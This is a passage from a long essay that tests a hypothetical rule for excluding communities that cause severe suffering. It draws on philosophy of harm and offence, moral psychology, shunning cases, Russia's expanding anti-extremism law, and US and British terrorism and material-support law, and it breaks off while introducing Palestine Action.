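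No study has tested the sample rule in this way, but an experiment could. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred six-person panels to be all liberal, all conservative or evenly mixed, and tell each panel to decide unanimously, by majority, or by letting any member exclude a community. Every panel would judge the same descriptions of communities, ranging from those that practise torture to those that hold demeaning beliefs. Some would come in matched pairs, such as a church and a left-wing commune that shun former members in the same way. Each exclusion could cost a real organisation a small donation, so that decisions had consequences.

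Members would record their own judgments before any discussion, to separate the effect of the voting rule from that of persuasion. Half the panels would see the whole list of cases at the start, and the others would decide each case without knowing what came next. If mixed panels that had to agree excluded the fewest communities only when they saw one case at a time, vote trading would probably explain the difference, and drafters would need to prevent it. If they excluded the fewest either way, treated the matched pairs alike and still excluded the torturers, drafters would have good reason to require agreement between the two sides.

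## Can harm be kept apart from offence?

A panel with a good voting rule can still go wrong if its members mistake their own disgust for someone else's suffering. The distinction between harm and offence is supposed to prevent this. If the distinction holds, the sample rule could expand to cover many kinds of suffering without excluding a creed merely because people resent it. Otherwise, almost any unpopular view could count as harmful.

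John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the harm principle in *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that society may use force against a person only "to prevent harm to others". Neither the person's own good nor other people's disapproval is a sufficient reason. Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, notes that the idea became more complicated each time Mill restated it. Mill ended up speaking of injuries to certain interests that ought to count as rights. He also found harm in unexpected places. For example, he accepted laws that forbade couples to marry unless they could support a family.

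In four volumes published between 1984 and 1988, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg examined what Mill's principle should mean. He defined harm as a setback to someone's interests that results from another person's wrongful act. Feinberg would not say that a shopkeeper is harmed when she loses customers to a better shop, because nobody has wronged her, even though she has suffered a setback. Nor would he count it as harm if a trespasser crossed her garden and left no trace, because the trespass would wrong her without setting back her interests.

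Feinberg treated offence separately from harm, as an unpleasant state, such as disgust, shame or anger, that another person wrongly causes. He thought the law could sometimes restrict offensive conduct, but only if the offence was serious enough. To judge this, he asked how intense the reaction would be in an ordinary person, how long it would last, whether people could easily avoid the conduct, and whether they had consented to the risk of it. Someone offended by a book, for example, has a weak complaint if they can close it. He then weighed the offence against how important the conduct was to the person engaging in it and how valuable it was to society.

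Feinberg illustrated these tests with an imaginary bus ride, on which a passenger who can't conveniently get off witnesses 31 disgusting or upsetting scenes. He would not have let the law punish people for doing such things in private just because the passenger knew about it.

Mill and Feinberg meant their principle to limit power. Proof of harm allows legislators to consider interfering, but they may still decide that the drawbacks would be too great. Under the sample rule, a finding of severe suffering is enough for the group to lose its share. A loose concept of harm is therefore more dangerous in the sample rule than in Mill's principle.

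### When everyone argues from harm

Harcourt recounts that in the 1960s the two sides in debates about morality and law mostly used different arguments. The English judge Patrick Devlin wanted homosexuality to remain a crime because he thought a society can't survive without a shared morality. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart answered with Mill's principle and asked for evidence. He said Devlin's claim deserved no more respect than the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Most legal philosophers thought Hart had won. The Model Penal Code, which influenced new criminal codes in about 34 American states, left out private sex between consenting adults because its drafters saw no harm in it.

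People who wanted restrictions then began to argue from harm themselves. Pornography is one of Harcourt's main examples. Its opponents had traditionally called it immoral, and liberals had replied that it hurt nobody. Catharine MacKinnon argued that it injured the women who appeared in it, the women its consumers assaulted, and women in general, by encouraging discrimination against them. Indianapolis adopted her model ordinance, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1985. Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted the city's premise that pornography contributes to lower pay for women and to rape, but he thought this demonstrated pornography's power as speech, which the constitution protects. The case therefore depended on the value of free speech, and Mill's principle couldn't settle how to weigh that value against the harm.

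Harcourt concluded that the harm principle had collapsed because of its own success. It could rule out restrictions on conduct that harmed nobody, but once each side could point to a nontrivial harm, people had to compare harms, and the principle gave them no way to do so. In his view, earlier liberals had limited what counted as harm only by relying on other values. Mill cared about human self-development, Hart about preventing misery, and Feinberg about autonomy and equal respect. These values were lost when liberals reduced the principle to a single sentence. In *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, Smith (2004) proposed abandoning the principle because it gives advocates an unearned rhetorical advantage.

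Harcourt considered the reply that the principle still works if people check the evidence more carefully. He answered that how strong a claim of harm looks to people depends on what they already think of pornography or public disorder. His answer seems only partly right, because whether house prices near a sex shop fell doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of sex shops. People may still disagree about how much a fall in prices matters.

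His history is also about how people argue, and he didn't claim that harm arguments had led to more enforcement. People can argue about everything in terms of harm and still ban less. After he wrote, the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state sodomy laws in 2003, and about half the states have since legalised recreational cannabis.

The sample rule is less prone to this kind of collapse because it uses "severe suffering" where Mill used "harm", and falling house prices are not suffering. But a tribunal would still have to compare a beaten child's pain with a shunned adult's loneliness, and the word "severe" would help little.

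### Does condemnation make people see suffering?

Someone who wanted to exclude a creed they disliked would have to claim that it makes people suffer. Some psychologists think people who condemn something will often make this claim sincerely. In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward proposed that people understand immorality through a template in which one person does wrong and another suffers, and that they supply a victim when a wrong has no obvious one.

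Five studies tested this. In the first, participants judged whether acts that researchers usually treat as harmless, such as sexual taboos, had victims. People who had to answer quickly saw more victims than people who had time to think. If people had been inventing victims to justify themselves, we would expect those with more time to see more. Two further studies found that such acts brought the idea of harm to mind automatically, and in the last two, thinking about the acts led people to perceive more suffering.

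In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) described a "dyadic loop", in which people condemn what they perceive as harmful and then perceive more harm in what they condemn. They used it to explain how moral views polarise.

An invented example shows what the loop could do to the sample rule. Two groups shun their former members in the same way, and the evidence puts the suffering at 50 on the 100-point scale. A judge's condemnation equals the suffering he perceives, plus 20 points if he already dislikes the group. His perception is the average of the evidence and his condemnation. Both numbers stay at 50 for the group he doesn't dislike. For the group he dislikes, his perception starts at 50 and his condemnation at 70, which raises his perception to 60 and his condemnation to 80. His perception then rises to 65 and eventually settles at 70.

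With the threshold at 90, both groups keep their shares. But if repeated reviews had lowered it to 70, as in the ratchet example, only the disliked group would lose its share. This is the lopsided pattern the stronger claim predicts, and it would appear even though the judge was honest throughout. Nobody has measured how strong the loop would be in a court.

Haidt's research suggests that people can condemn an act without thinking it hurts anyone. In 1993 he, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States about offensive but victimless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Students at elite universities mostly saw these acts as matters of convention or taste. Most other participants, especially poorer ones, condemned them, and their emotional reactions predicted their judgments better than their views about harm did.

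In later interviews, Haidt and his colleagues asked students about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using contraception. Students often suggested a harm, conceded that the story ruled it out, and still called the act wrong. An article in The Psychologist explains that Haidt's side treats these claims of harm as convenient justifications that people produce after judging the act.

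Neither side has clearly won. The psychologist Edward Royzman and his colleagues reported in 2015 that many people who condemned the siblings didn't believe the act was as harmless as described, which weakens Haidt's interpretation. Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, doubted that Gray's template could account for everything researchers had found about moral judgment. Haidt and colleagues, in a reply on the website of SPSP, a professional society for psychologists, accused Gray's group of switching between a strong claim and a weak one, in which "harm" is broad enough to include damage to institutions or to the spirit.

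An anecdote from Gray's side shows why harm is hard to separate from offence. According to SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a Southern Baptist preacher thanked the researchers for recognising that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they thought it harmful. The congregation may have been sincere, but people can believe that gay marriage damages society without identifying anyone who is in severe pain.

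Gray's studies show that people readily perceive a victim, but not that they would perceive suffering anywhere near as bad as torture, or would keep perceiving it after being asked who was suffering and how. Encouragingly, many of the students in Haidt's interviews gave up particular claims of harm when the interviewer pointed out the facts, though they kept their condemnation. A tribunal that required a named victim and allowed cross-examination might get the same result.

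### Can words injure?

The demeaning creed would be easier to exclude if words and ideas could do the same damage as physical attacks. In a 2017 New York Times essay, reprinted by Gulf News as *When is speech violent?*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argued that certain types of speech can be a form of violence, because words can cause stress and prolonged stress can make people ill and shorten their lives.

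Barrett did not count merely offensive speech as harmful. An odious lecture causes brief stress, which the body can withstand, whereas worrying about one's safety for long periods does physical damage. She thought universities could reasonably refuse to host the provocateur Milo Yiannopoulos, whom she considered part of a campaign of abuse. She did not object to their hosting Charles Murray, a political scientist who argues that genes help explain racial differences in IQ scores.

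In *Why It's a Bad Idea to Tell Students Words Are Violence*, Haidt and Lukianoff accepted that chronic stress damages the body. But they objected that Lisa Feldman Barrett's premises show only that words can cause physical harm, not that they are violence (quoted in MindBlog's *Why it's a bad idea to tell students that words are violence*, 2017). Heavy homework can also cause prolonged stress, and nobody calls it violence. They added that Yiannopoulos's talk would have been over in two hours and that students could have stayed away (quoted in Hot Air's *Why it's not a good idea to equate speech with violence*, 2017).

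Haidt and Lukianoff are right about the word "violence", but this wouldn't save the creed. The sample rule refers to suffering, and a person who becomes ill after years of abuse has suffered, whatever we call the abuse. Their point about the two-hour talk is more useful. It relies on duration and avoidability, two of Feinberg's tests. Barrett also relies on duration, and disagrees with Haidt and Lukianoff mainly about a fact, whether the talk was a single event or part of a long period of hostility that students couldn't escape.

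Barrett's conclusions about the two speakers don't follow from her biological argument. She distinguished them largely by whether they offered something to debate. Murray presents a hypothesis, and she thought Yiannopoulos does not. But a student might worry about Murray's claims for years and forget Yiannopoulos within a week, so the physical effects could be the reverse of what her distinction requires. Someone who starts with a test of bodily harm can thus end up judging speakers by how worthwhile they seem, and a rule applied that way could come to cover disliked views.

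The health evidence is also weaker for some effects than for others. Barrett mentioned that chronic stress shortens telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, but a 2016 meta-analysis by Maya Mathur and colleagues found a correlation of only about −0.06 between perceived stress and telomere length.

Why Evolution Is True's *Why speech isn't violence* (2017) raised the further problem that people describe defensible speech, such as criticism of Islam, as stressful. If the test is how upset the listeners are, the least tolerant group gets the most power to exclude others. Feinberg avoided this by giving little weight to unusual sensitivity. Nautilus' *How to Defuse Offensive Speech* notes that Barrett herself advises people to practise breaking unpleasant feelings down into physical sensations. Some distress may therefore depend on habits that the listener can change, though it would be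 cruel to say this to a child whose classmates bully her every day.

In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that the law shouldn't protect people from offence at all. He thought hate speech does harm by attacking people's standing as equal members of society. He imagined a Muslim man walking with his children past a sign that says not to serve Muslims or let them in. Such signs undermine the man's assurance that others will treat him decently, and show other bigots that they are not alone.

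Waldron's distinction is clearer than Barrett's because it doesn't depend on how anyone feels. The man might not be upset by the sign and still be less secure, while a believer might be furious at a cartoon of a prophet without losing any standing. In Feinberg's terms, the sign has set back the man's interest in living securely among his neighbours. The weak point is the factual premise that hate speech reduces this security. Waldron supported it mostly with argument and examples, and the effect of one sign is hard to separate from the effects of many others.

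Even if he is right, he has justified only restrictions on certain public statements. It doesn't follow that people who hold contemptuous beliefs should lose their share of the future. The sample rule also would not cover a loss of standing unless that loss caused severe suffering.

### Shunning and the demeaning creed

The table applies Feinberg's definition of harm and his tests for offence to the last two cases under the sample rule.

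| Question | Shunning | A creed that others find demeaning |
|---|---|---|
| Does it set back an interest? | Yes, if people lose their family, friends or work | Not if the believers have no dealings with them |
| Is it a wrongful act? | Disputed, since people may usually choose their company | Not if the believers do nothing to anyone |
| How intense is the distress? | Often severe at first | Usually resentment, but perhaps worse for a child who believes it |
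| How long does it last? | Perhaps for life | As long as people think about it |
| Can people avoid it? | Only by staying in the community | Easily from a distance, hardly at all for a child raised in it |
| Did they consent? | Perhaps, if they joined as adults | Outsiders didn't, and neither did children |

The distinction between harm and offence holds well for outsiders. If the believers live in another galaxy, their critics know about the creed but have no contact with it, and Feinberg would not accept that bare knowledge as a reason to punish the believers. This holds even if the critics are intensely angry, because they could avoid most of their anger by turning their attention elsewhere.

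The case is different for a girl who grows up among people who teach her that women are worth less than men. She can't leave, she never agreed to be taught this, and the teaching lasts throughout her childhood. If it limits her education or leaves her permanently afraid, it has set back her interests. A tribunal would need to know what the adults do to her. It might find that the creed causes no severe suffering in one community and a great deal in another, so the creed's content would be a poor guide to whether anyone should lose a share.

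Shunning is harder because the facts and the moral question are both in dispute. Nobody has a right to a former friend's company, so one person who stops calling has done no wrong. Ordering a woman's parents and children to cut her off, and threatening to shun them too if they refuse, looks more like a wrongful act. Avoidability doesn't help much, since she could avoid being shunned only by pretending to believe. An adult convert may have consented, but someone whose parents had her baptised at twelve hardly did.

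Courts have disagreed about whether people can sue a church for shunning them. In 1975 Pennsylvania's supreme court allowed a farmer, Robert Bear, to sue the Reformed Mennonite Church, which he said had turned his family against him and ruined his business. In 1987 a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim by Janice Paul, a former Jehovah's Witness. It held that shunning was a protected religious practice and that her emotional injuries were not enough to override that protection.

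Norway has come closer to an exclusion rule. In 2022 it denied the Jehovah's Witnesses state grants and registration as a religious community, partly because officials thought that shunning pressured members to stay and harmed children. A district court upheld the denial in 2024, but an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2025.

### Evidence of lasting injury

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. A 2015 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Julianne Holt-Lunstad found that socially isolated people were about 29 percent more likely than others to die during the studies. But most of the isolated people had not been shunned, and poor health can cause isolation.

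A better study would recruit young members of strict religious communities, some of which shun former members and some of which don't, before any of them left. Researchers would follow everyone who left for ten years after their departure, using hospital records, earnings and suicide attempts as well as interviews. People who leave any strict community may lose their faith and sense of purpose, so the comparison would help separate those losses from the effects of shunning. If 30 percent of those who were shunned had disabling depression after ten years, compared with 20 percent of the others, shunning would account for up to 10 percentage points, provided the communities were otherwise alike.

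Researchers could then use the same measures with survivors of torture. If the lasting damage from shunning was similar, it would be hard to deny that shunning can cause severe suffering. If the two groups of leavers were no different on these measures after a year or two, the case for including shunning would be much weaker. Neither result would show whether shunning is wrongful or whether an adult convert consented to it.

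In the case of the creed, researchers would have to separate what people believe from how they treat others. Such research can easily go wrong. In 2014, the public health researcher Mark Hatzenbuehler and his colleagues reported that gay, lesbian and bisexual Americans who lived among highly prejudiced people died about 12 years earlier than those who lived among the least prejudiced. Another researcher couldn't reproduce the result, and Hatzenbuehler's team later found a coding error. After they corrected it, the association disappeared.

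Even a correct result of that kind could have come from discrimination or assaults, which are acts. The relevant comparison would be between people who know about the creed and people who don't, where neither group has any dealings with the believers. If the knowledge alone caused lasting illness in people of ordinary sensitivity, it would be much harder to dismiss their complaint as offence.

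## Russia's anti-extremism law

In 2009 a Russian court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses in the southern port of Taganrog, partly because two Orthodox priests and five Orthodox believers testified that the group's literature had offended them. The court applied an anti-extremism law that parliament had passed in 2002, when skinhead gangs were attacking foreigners in Russian cities and the army was fighting separatists in Chechnya.

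The State Duma's *Federal Law No. 114 FZ on Counteraction of Extremist Activities* (2002) opens by stating its purpose, which is to protect people's rights and freedoms, the constitutional system, and the country's integrity and security. It works as a harm-based exclusion rule. A court can dissolve an organisation whose extremist activity has damaged people's rights, health or property, or poses a real threat of doing so. The state then takes any property left after the organisation's debts are paid, and anyone who continues its activities commits a crime.

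The law defines extremist activity with a list. Some items are violent or plainly dangerous, such as terrorism, seizing power and forming illegal armed groups. Others are much vaguer, such as "the abasement of national dignity" and propaganda that people are superior or inferior because of their religion, ethnicity or language. Forum 18, a news service that covers religious freedom, notes that Russia had signed a treaty in Shanghai in 2001 that defined extremism more narrowly, as only violent acts and the planning of them.

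### The words about violence

Legislators amended the definition in 2006 and 2007. In 2006 they added publicly justifying terrorism and slandering officials by accusing them of extremism. The 2002 definition included inciting "social hatred associated with violence or calls for violence". The most important change deleted the reference to violence, so the amended definition includes inciting social discord of any kind. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Taganrog LRO and Others v. Russia* (2022), dated this deletion to 2006, but it appears to belong to the July 2007 law.

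The table shows where the definition required violence before and after the amendments.

| Conduct | 2002 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the constitutional system | Only by force | Only by force |
| Inciting social discord | Only if linked to violence or calls for it | Violence not required |
| Inciting racial, national or religious discord | Violence not required | Violence not required |
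| Claiming that people are superior because of their religion or ethnicity | Violence not required | Violence not required |

In the 2002 text, the phrase about violence most naturally applies only to social hatred, although the European Court described the amendment as removing a general requirement of violence. On that reading, from the day the law took effect, judges could have banned a church for inciting religious discord or for preaching that its members were superior.

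The law is a poor example of a narrow rule that broadened over time. Verkhovsky (2025), in *Examining Counter-Extremism and Religion during the Late Putin Era*, argues that the law's designers wanted to prosecute both ordinary security threats and views the authorities found unacceptable.

### The targets in order

Most of the first bans were in cases that the drafters had talked about, so the category had hardly widened yet. In 2003 the Supreme Court listed al-Qaeda and 14 other militant or Islamist organisations as terrorist under a related law, and in 2004 a court in Omsk banned neo-pagan groups that displayed swastikas and preached racial superiority.

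In 2006, before legislators deleted the law's words about violence, a court in Nizhny Novgorod lowered the threshold for "enmity". It convicted Stanislav Dmitrievsky, who ran the Russian-Chechen Friendship Society, of inciting enmity because his newspaper had printed statements by two Chechen separatist leaders. The statements blamed Moscow for the war but did not call for violence. According to a later judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, the regional prosecutor used the conviction to get the society dissolved. Dmitrievsky was a critic of the war, so the case also suggests selective enforcement.

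Courts next applied the law to Islamic literature. In 2007 a Moscow court banned Russian translations of 14 books by Said Nursi, a Turkish theologian who died in 1960 and had not advocated violence. The Supreme Court banned an alleged organisation of his followers in 2008 and the missionary movement Tablighi Jamaat in 2009. Here too, judges lowered the threshold for extremism by treating ordinary claims that one faith is the true one as propaganda of superiority.

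Each banned book made further cases easier to bring, much as Volokh predicted, because prosecutors only had to show that someone was distributing it and no longer had to prove that its contents were extremist. The federal list of extremist materials had 14 entries when the justice ministry first published it in 2007. By the end of 2025 it had 5,489, according to *Counter-Extremism in 2025* (2026) by SOVA Center, a Moscow group that monitors racist violence and the misuse of laws against it. The list now grows slowly. It gained 35 entries in 2025, and only two were the work of radical Russian nationalists, who had once produced most of the material added.

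The campaign against the Jehovah's Witnesses began as selective enforcement. In January 2007 a deputy prosecutor general wrote to regional prosecutors about foreign religious groups whose activities "do not formally violate the provisions of Russian law", and told them to check that regulators were looking for extremism in the groups' publications. An expert in Rostov found hostility towards other churches in the Witnesses' literature, but nothing that encouraged readers to act on it. The regional court still declared 34 of their publications extremist when it banned the Taganrog group. In 2015 parliament exempted the Bible, the Quran and the main Jewish and Buddhist scriptures from such rulings, but two years later a court banned the Witnesses' translation of the Bible.

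In April 2017 the Supreme Court dissolved the Jehovah's Witnesses' national centre and all 395 local organisations. Of the local organisations, 387 had never faced a charge of extremism. The court extended the law to them, reasoning that the national centre had financed and directed them all. About 175,000 believers then had to choose between praying alone and risking prosecution. Courts convicted 124 of them in 2025 and sent 38 to prison. In the same year, SOVA counted 42 people convicted of taking part in Russian nationalist and neo-Nazi groups, the law's original targets.

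In June 2021, three months before a parliamentary election, a Moscow court banned the organisations of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Prosecutors said that he was preparing to change the constitutional order "under the guise of liberal slogans". The law still required force for this offence, so the judges had to interpret that requirement very loosely. In the same month, legislators barred people involved in organisations banned as extremist from standing for election. In *Selishcheva and Others v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held that "involvement" was too vague and that officials had applied it to lawful activities. SOVA knew of four people convicted in 2023 of donating to Navalny's organisations, 20 in 2024 and about 94 in 2025.

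The Supreme Court then began banning movements that had no members. It declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist in November 2023 and an "Anti-Russian Separatist Movement" in June 2024. Neither organisation exists in Russia, according to *Expansion of anti-extremism and anti-terrorism legislation*, a report from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). An "International Satanist movement" followed in July 2025. These rulings are an extreme case of extension by a court, because judges can decide afterwards who belongs. Police raided gay bars within days of the LGBT ruling, and courts later fined people for displaying rainbow flags, as AM 920 The Answer's *Russia bans a prominent LGBTQ+ rights group as extremist* reports.

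After banning organisations that did not exist, Russia banned real ones. The Moscow Times' *Russian Court Outlaws Top LGBTQ+ Rights Group as 'Extremist'* (2026) reports that a St. Petersburg court banned the country's leading gay rights group in April 2026. By May the authorities had also banned Memorial, which shared the 2022 Nobel Peace Prize for documenting Soviet and later repression. Human Rights Without Frontiers (2026) describes a secret trial.

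Legislators kept adding offences. Since the autumn of 2025, it has been illegal to knowingly search for extremist materials, even without sharing them. SOVA had heard of only three cases by the following spring. In the first, a student was fined 3,000 roubles for looking up the symbols of a Ukrainian regiment.

The law's reach widened through amendments, lower thresholds, court rulings and selective enforcement. None of these required ordinary Russians to use the word "extremism" differently, so concept creep in the strict sense explains little of the widening. A shortage of clear cases does not explain it well either, because the campaign against Jehovah's Witnesses began in 2007 and racist killings, which were clear cases, peaked in Russia around 2008.

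### What two European bodies blamed

In 2012 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, issued an opinion on the law's definition of extremism. The commission's *Russia*, which summarises the opinion, concludes that broad and imprecise wording gave officials "too wide discretion". Some items in the definition did not require violence, and people couldn't tell from the text what they had to avoid. The commission wanted the item on discord to require violence explicitly. It also warned that officials could use the item on superiority against almost any religion that tries to convert people. Russian officials replied that the Supreme Court's guidelines and their own good faith would prevent abuse, but the commission did not think this was enough. Russia banned the Jehovah's Witnesses nationwide in 2017.

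In the Taganrog case, the European Court of Human Rights agreed that the law's wording was a problem, but it also blamed the Russian courts. The definition of extremism let prosecutors charge people for entirely peaceful worship, and judges failed to restrain them. The Court found that these two defects together made the ban unlawful. It also saw signs, in the order of events, of "a policy of intolerance" designed to make Jehovah's Witnesses abandon their faith. If there was such a policy, a better-drafted law might have made officials' work harder without stopping them.

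The judgment came too late to show whether an outside court could narrow the law. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and on 7 June, the day of the judgment, the State Duma voted not to carry out any ruling the Court had issued since mid-March.

### Vague words or unchecked power?

People who blame the law's wording can point to convictions that brought the government no apparent benefit. In 2025 SOVA analysed 157 court decisions about the repeated display of banned symbols. About 55 percent involved the symbols of a prison subculture, mostly in tattoos. A man in Dagestan got a criminal record for a picture of a pit bull that is popular with car enthusiasts. Courts punished one Moscow resident seven times for posting portraits of Joseph Goebbels to accuse *supporters of Ukraine* of brainwashing Russians. Police and judges seem to have applied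 the loose wording mechanically, and a definition that required the promotion of violence would probably have spared all these people.

A requirement of force probably would not have spared Navalny, since the law still contained one when the court banned his organisations. The authorities could also use other laws, and had already imprisoned him over an old fraud case. In 2004 they had dissolved the Jehovah's Witnesses' Moscow organisation under a law on religion, without calling it extremist. Without the 2002 law, the Witnesses' books might have stayed off a national list for longer, but there is little reason to think officials would have left the Witnesses alone.

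In 2011 the Supreme Court tried to narrow the law by telling judges that criticism of religious beliefs is not in itself incitement to hatred. In 2021 it added that people who worship together after a ban do not commit a crime merely by doing so. Courts nevertheless convicted 126 Jehovah's Witnesses in 2024 and 124 in 2025. In December 2025 the Supreme Court repeated its guidance on criticising beliefs and extended similar protection to criticism of politicians, as The Moscow Times (2025) reported. Parliament made its one substantial concession in 2018, when it replaced criminal prosecution with a fine for a first offence of inciting hatred without violence. Criminal convictions under that article then fell sharply, so clear instructions can reduce convictions when the government wants them to.

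The timing also supports the explanation based on power. The law's items on discord and superiority have hardly changed since 2007, but its targets have changed with politics. SOVA Center's *Inappropriate Enforcement of Anti-Extremist Legislation in Russia in 2012* (2013) reports that misuse of the law had mostly affected religious groups for nearly 11 years, and that the balance began to shift in 2012, the year Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency after large street protests. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the number of people SOVA knew had been tried for speech rose from 426 in 2023 to 731 in 2025, though the total includes related offences such as justifying terrorism, and part of the rise reflects better information. In 2025, 69 percent of people convicted of pro-Ukrainian statements went to prison, compared with 41 percent of those convicted of ethnic hatred. The first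 group often faced heavier charges, which the government itself chose.

For the earlier years, the timing of events doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Putin had ended the direct election of governors in 2004, and his party dominated the parliament that amended the law in 2006 and 2007. A government that controls the legislature can loosen any definition that restricts it, so loose wording may be a result of unchecked power.

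A better comparison is Germany, where the rule is also vague but judges can refuse the government. The constitution lets the Constitutional Court ban parties that seek to undermine the "free democratic basic order". The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. The second ban led prosecutors to investigate more than 100,000 suspected communists. The court has not banned a party since, although federal and state authorities twice asked it to ban the far-right NPD. The first case collapsed in 2003 because the party's leadership included government informants. In the second, the court held in 2017 that the NPD's aims were unconstitutional but refused a ban because the party had no realistic prospect of achieving them. In 2024 the court took away the party's state funding for six years but left it free to contest elections.

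German officials also refused the Jehovah's Witnesses the legal status that the large churches have, arguing that Witnesses were disloyal because they do not vote. The Constitutional Court rejected that reasoning in 2000, and the Witnesses in Berlin obtained the status in 2006. In Germany, then, officials used a vague standard against unpopular groups, including one that Russia later banned, and judges restrained them. Germany differs from Russia in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that independent judges made the difference.

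## Terrorism and material-support laws in the United States and Britain

Terrorism law in the United States and Britain has widened since the 1990s, even though neither government can dismiss a judge for ruling against it. Much of the widening concerns people who help terrorists without hurting anybody themselves. The sample rule doesn't mention helpers, but someone would probably soon propose that a group that trades with torturers should also lose its share.

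### From helping an attack to helping a group

In 1994 Congress made it a crime to give "material support", such as money, lodging or weapons, if the giver knows or intends that it will help someone commit certain violent crimes. The law exempted humanitarian aid to people who took no direct part in the violence.

In 1996 Congress made it a crime to knowingly give material support to any foreign group that the Secretary of State has listed as a terrorist organisation, even if the support has no link to a violent act. Congress reasoned that such groups are so tainted by their crimes that any contribution helps them commit more. It also narrowed the humanitarian exemption to medicine and religious materials.

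The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, added "expert advice or assistance" to the banned forms of support and raised the maximum sentence from 10 to 15 years. After courts found some of the terms too vague, Congress defined them more tightly in 2004. For example, "training" had to teach a specific skill. Congress also required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the group was on the list or engaged in terrorism.

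In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court considered how far the 1996 offence reached. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group then fighting the Turkish state, to settle disputes peacefully under international law and to petition the United Nations. The Court ruled six to three that this would be a crime and that the constitution allowed Congress to make it one.

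Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that help with peaceful work can free up resources for violence. It can also lend a group legitimacy, which helps it recruit and raise money, and it can damage relations with allies such as Turkey. He added that a group might open negotiations only to gain time to rearm. Roberts thought judges should respect the government's assessment of these dangers. But he stressed that Americans could still praise the PKK, or even join it, as long as they did not work under its direction or in coordination with it. He also said the Court was not suggesting that Congress could apply the same ban to domestic groups.

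Justice Breyer, dissenting, accepted that money can be diverted but asked how teaching a group to petition the UN could help it get weapons. The government had offered no evidence that it could. He also saw no natural limit to the argument about legitimacy, because independent praise, which the law permits, also lends a group legitimacy. He would have applied the law only to people who knew or intended that their help would further violence, which is close to the 1994 offence.

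A supporters' clause in the sample rule would raise the same question. Suppose a community sends mediators to persuade torturers to release their captives. On Roberts's reasoning, the mediators give the torturers legitimacy and time, so the community could lose its share for trying to stop torture. If the clause covered only help given with the knowledge or intent that it would further torture, it would not apply to the mediators.

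### Refugees who paid under threat

Immigration law uses the term "material support" far more broadly. Under the Patriot Act and a 2005 law, any two or more people who use weapons against others for a motive other than money can count as a terrorist organisation, even if no official has listed them. The law makes no exception for rebels fighting a dictatorship or for allies of the United States. Supporting such a group can disqualify a person from asylum or resettlement.

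The law also makes no explicit exception for people who were forced to give support. In 2018 the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, ruled that a Salvadoran woman had given material support to guerrillas who kidnapped her in 1990 and made her cook, clean and wash clothes for them. The advocacy group Human Rights First estimated in 2009 that the terrorism provisions had affected more than 18,000 refugees and asylum seekers, and that over 7,500 cases were on hold.

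The government had begun granting waivers in 2006, first for Karen refugees who had supported rebels in Burma. In 2007 it extended them to some people who had acted under duress. Later that year Congress removed several groups from the definition, including groups linked to the Hmong and Montagnards, many of whom had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War. From 2014 officials could also excuse insignificant support, such as selling a fighter a meal.

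This history counts against the stronger claim that rules grow to cover what their makers dislike. Few members of Congress wanted to exclude old allies or kidnapped women, and the law excluded them because its drafters had written it so broadly. But officials could choose which groups' supporters to excuse, and courts had little power to review a refusal. A rule can therefore grow by accident and still exclude mainly people who are disliked, because others get waivers.

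### The British definition

Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, terrorism must involve serious violence, serious damage to property, danger to another person's life, a serious risk to public health or safety, or serious disruption of an electronic system. The person must also intend to influence a government or intimidate the public, unless they use firearms or explosives. In every case, they must want to advance a political, religious or ideological cause.

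Britain's previous definition of terrorism required violence for political ends or to put the public in fear. In 1998, the government proposed including serious property damage, citing the destructive campaigns of animal rights activists. In 2006, Parliament extended the definition to attempts to influence international organisations and let the Home Secretary ban groups that glorify terrorism. In 2008, it extended the definition to racial causes.

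Mohammed Gul, a law student in London, had posted videos online of insurgents attacking British and American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. His lawyers argued that attacks on soldiers in a war were not terrorism. In *R v Gul* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the legal definition of terrorism covered such attacks and upheld his conviction, but it was concerned that the definition was so broad. The government said that prosecutors would use their discretion sensibly. The judges replied that Parliament should not leave it to an unelected official to decide what is criminal, and that prosecutors have no control over how the police use their powers to stop and detain people. Parliament did not narrow the definition in response.

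The Court of Appeal narrowed Britain's legal definition of terrorism in 2016. Police at Heathrow had held David Miranda for almost nine hours in 2013 because he was carrying secret documents that the American contractor Edward Snowden had leaked to Miranda's partner, the journalist Glenn Greenwald. A lower court had accepted that publishing such material could be terrorism if it endangered lives, even if the publisher had no idea that it would. In *Miranda*, the Court of Appeal held that the person must intend to endanger lives or be reckless about doing so. The judges still found that the police had stopped Miranda lawfully, so the narrower definition mostly helped later journalists.

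Inviting support for a banned group was already a crime. In 2019 Parliament also made it a crime to express an opinion that supports a banned group while being reckless about whether this will encourage others to support it.

### Palestine Action

Huda Ammori and Richard Barnard founded the British group Palestine Action in 2020. It attacks the premises of companies that it links to Israel's military, mainly the arms manufacturer Elbit. In June 2025 its activists broke into an air force base and sprayed paint on two military aircraft. Police estimated the damage at £7 million. Within two weeks, Parliament approved a single order banning the group and two other organisations.

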